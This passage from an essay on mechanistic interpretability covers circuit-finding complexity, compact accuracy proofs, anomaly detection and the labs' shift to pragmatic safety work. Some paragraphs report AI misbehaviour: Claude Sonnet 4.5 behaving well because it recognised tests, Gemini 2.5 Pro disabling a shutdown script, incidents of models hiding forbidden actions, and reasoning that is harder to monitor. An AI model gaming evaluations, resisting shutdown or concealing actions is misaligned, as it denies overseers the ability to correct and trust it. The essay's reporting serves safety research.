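k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons if and only if the group exists. For a group of ten, that is 45 acquaintances, ten people and the two extra neurons, or 57 in all. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to find such groups.

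Settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty, because no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage. Assuming that the circuit is small doesn't help either. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that being able to observe and change everything in a network doesn't make it easy to answer questions about it.

These results concern the worst case. A network built from a list of acquaintances may be very different from one trained on text, and training might produce networks whose small circuits are easy to find. Similarly, delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the best one is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues call their work preliminary and recommend looking for methods that exploit the structure of particular networks. The theorems also don't settle whether a fast method could always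 find a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest.

Researchers don't necessarily need the smallest circuit. For a single input, a computer can remove neurons one at a time, keep each removal that leaves the output unchanged, and stop when removing any remaining neuron would change the output. With 1,000 neurons this takes at most 500,500 runs, but the resulting circuit may be much larger than the smallest one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that some other modest questions of this kind are tractable.

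Checking a circuit on one input takes only one run, so it is much easier than finding a small circuit. Checking it on every input is harder, because a language model has too many possible inputs to try.

### Proving how accurate a model is

For very small models, people can replace a sample of tests with a proof. The networks in Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs are tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most.

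A proof that uses this mechanism might group the inputs by their largest number and work out the worst case for each group, in which the other numbers draw away as much attention as possible and push the output as far as possible towards a wrong answer. If the model is right in that case, it is right on the whole group. The share of all inputs that fall in the groups that pass is a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

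Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to 151 models. Shorter proofs generally needed more knowledge of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a better guarantee. These results support using proof length to measure understanding. But the proof doesn't have to be readable, because a computer can check it, as Lean checked the Riemann proof, and because people had to understand the mechanism before they could write the proof.

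Small irregularities in the weights, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, are the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. A proof has to allow for all the errors pushing in the same harmful direction. Suppose 100 errors could each change a score by 0.1. The proof must allow for a total change of 10. The typical total would be about 1 (√100 × 0.1) if the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way. With hundreds of parts over many layers, the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

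Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later extended the method to small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and checking the guarantee was three times as fast as trying every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from previously published explanations alone. Trying to prove a guarantee can evidently reveal gaps in an explanation that had seemed adequate.

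Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross (2024), in *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes*, found a short account of an entire MLP layer. The network does modular addition, in which counting starts again after the highest number, as on a clock. Each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the area under the whole curve. More neurons improve the approximation without lengthening the explanation. A circuit with hundreds of components can therefore be easy to understand if they all follow one rule. The researchers could also bound the error that the short account introduces.

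### Explanations for machines

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has dropped the requirement that people be able to read an explanation. It wants explanations that an algorithm can find and use, even if they are as complicated as the network they explain.

Paul Christiano, who founded the center, described one use in a 2022 post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. In training, it predicts pictures of the diamond because the diamond is there. Later it might predict the same picture because a thief has tampered with the camera. An algorithm that had an explanation of the training cases could check whether that explanation also accounts for the new prediction, and raise an alarm if it doesn't, without anyone having to read the explanation.

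The center also accepts arguments short of proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, look for rules that treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. If two features are each active on 10% of prompts, the first estimate is that both are active on 1%. An argument that one activates the other would raise the estimate. Such reasoning can treat the 100 small errors as likely to cancel out, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst case. But the estimate can be badly wrong if nobody has noticed a connection.

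No one can yet produce this kind of explanation for a large language model. If they could, people would learn from an alarm that the model had reached its answer in an unfamiliar way, but not what that way was or whether it was harmful. The alarm would make them safer, but they would not understand the behaviour any better, which is consistent with the conclusion of the argument from size.

### Answering one question at a time

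A person who can read parts of a large graph can also use it to answer particular questions. Few people would want to study all of Ameisen and colleagues' map of 2,931 addition features. But someone who wants to know what makes the model output a number ending in 5 can select the features that promote such numbers and look at their largest inputs. These include features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and a number ending in 7 to one ending in 8.

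It is sometimes possible to show that something holds for every feature without looking at any of them. Ameisen and colleagues ask whether a feature could recognise sums of 5 directly from features for the two numbers. Its input would be one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, so

input for 1 + 4 + input for 2 + 3 = input for 1 + 3 + input for 2 + 4

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left-hand side is more than twice its threshold. At least one of the inputs on the right must then exceed the threshold, so the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in one step, which explains why the graph contains intermediate features for particular pairs of digits. This argument covers all 2,931 features, and a reader can follow it in a minute.

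The answers are only as accurate as the feature labels. Addition features are unusually easy to label because a researcher can test each one on all 10,000 problems. When Ameisen and colleagues used only examples of ordinary text, they made numerous mistakes, such as labeling a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for sums ending in 5. They expect dozens of features related to refusing a request to be even harder to tell apart.

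### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, a leading interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete understanding looks far out of reach. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

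Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become better at noticing when it was being tested and behaved well in order to pass. When researchers found a direction in its internal activity that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a circuit explanation of any kind to do this.

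Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

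The team also regrets part of its own earlier work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but split a model's internal activity into features instead of imitating an MLP. Researchers measured progress by how accurately a few active features could reproduce that activity, but Nanda and colleagues say this taught them little about what the method was good for. They learned more by testing predictions. For instance, they expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't. The features were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

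A pragmatic approach can still aim for understanding. Nanda and colleagues praise an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. This tests what people can find out about a model, whether or not they can picture the whole mechanism. A similar experiment would be a fair test of a large circuit explanation. One group would receive the explanation, another would not, and researchers would compare how well each group answers new questions.

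### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, has since moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

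Researchers have more need to look at a model's internal activity, partly because reading its written reasoning may become less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The simple method that explained Gemini's behaviour might not work on such models.

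Another reason is that AI systems have begun to cause incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey says investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the situation led to its decision. These questions are about a single event, and a large graph could help answer them even if nobody understood all of it.

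### The case for complete explanations

Not everyone thinks the field should settle for this. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that researchers who insist on a plan for impact will miss discoveries of that kind. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues accept that the first reader might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But they think too many researchers already do, because it's enjoyable.

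*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the way pragmatic researchers judge their work. It argues that methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, yet both are judged on the same tasks, so researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This is a real risk if every task is about changing a model's behaviour, but less so for tasks like finding the hidden goal.

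Cammarata makes the most optimistic argument, that complete understanding may be closer than people think. Cammarata trained versions of an image model that differed in size by a factor of 300, looked at their neurons directly, and found all the versions broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large version has separate neurons for specific cars. This is the first nontrivial network of which Cammarata feels able to say "I mostly understand" it, and Cammarata hopes that AI agents will run large numbers of experiments to test explanations of other models. Neel Nanda reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and considers the most ambitious vision of the field probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.

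Legible neurons in an image model are still far from a complete account of Claude or GPT-6. Responding to work by Cammarata's company, Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs. The post also recalls that people first wanted to reverse-engineer language models partly to anticipate dangerous behaviour. Investigating incidents one at a time doesn't do that, because someone has to know which question to ask.

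People could also use a complete explanation to rule things out without taking it in. Suppose a bank wants to be sure that an applicant's nationality doesn't affect a model's loan decisions. A computer could search a graph with millions of edges for every route from nationality to the decision and add up their effects. Finding no important route in today's attribution graphs would prove little, because the influence might pass through error nodes or through attention patterns that the graphs don't explain. Pruning a graph to make it readable would make the search even less reliable, because it might remove an important route.
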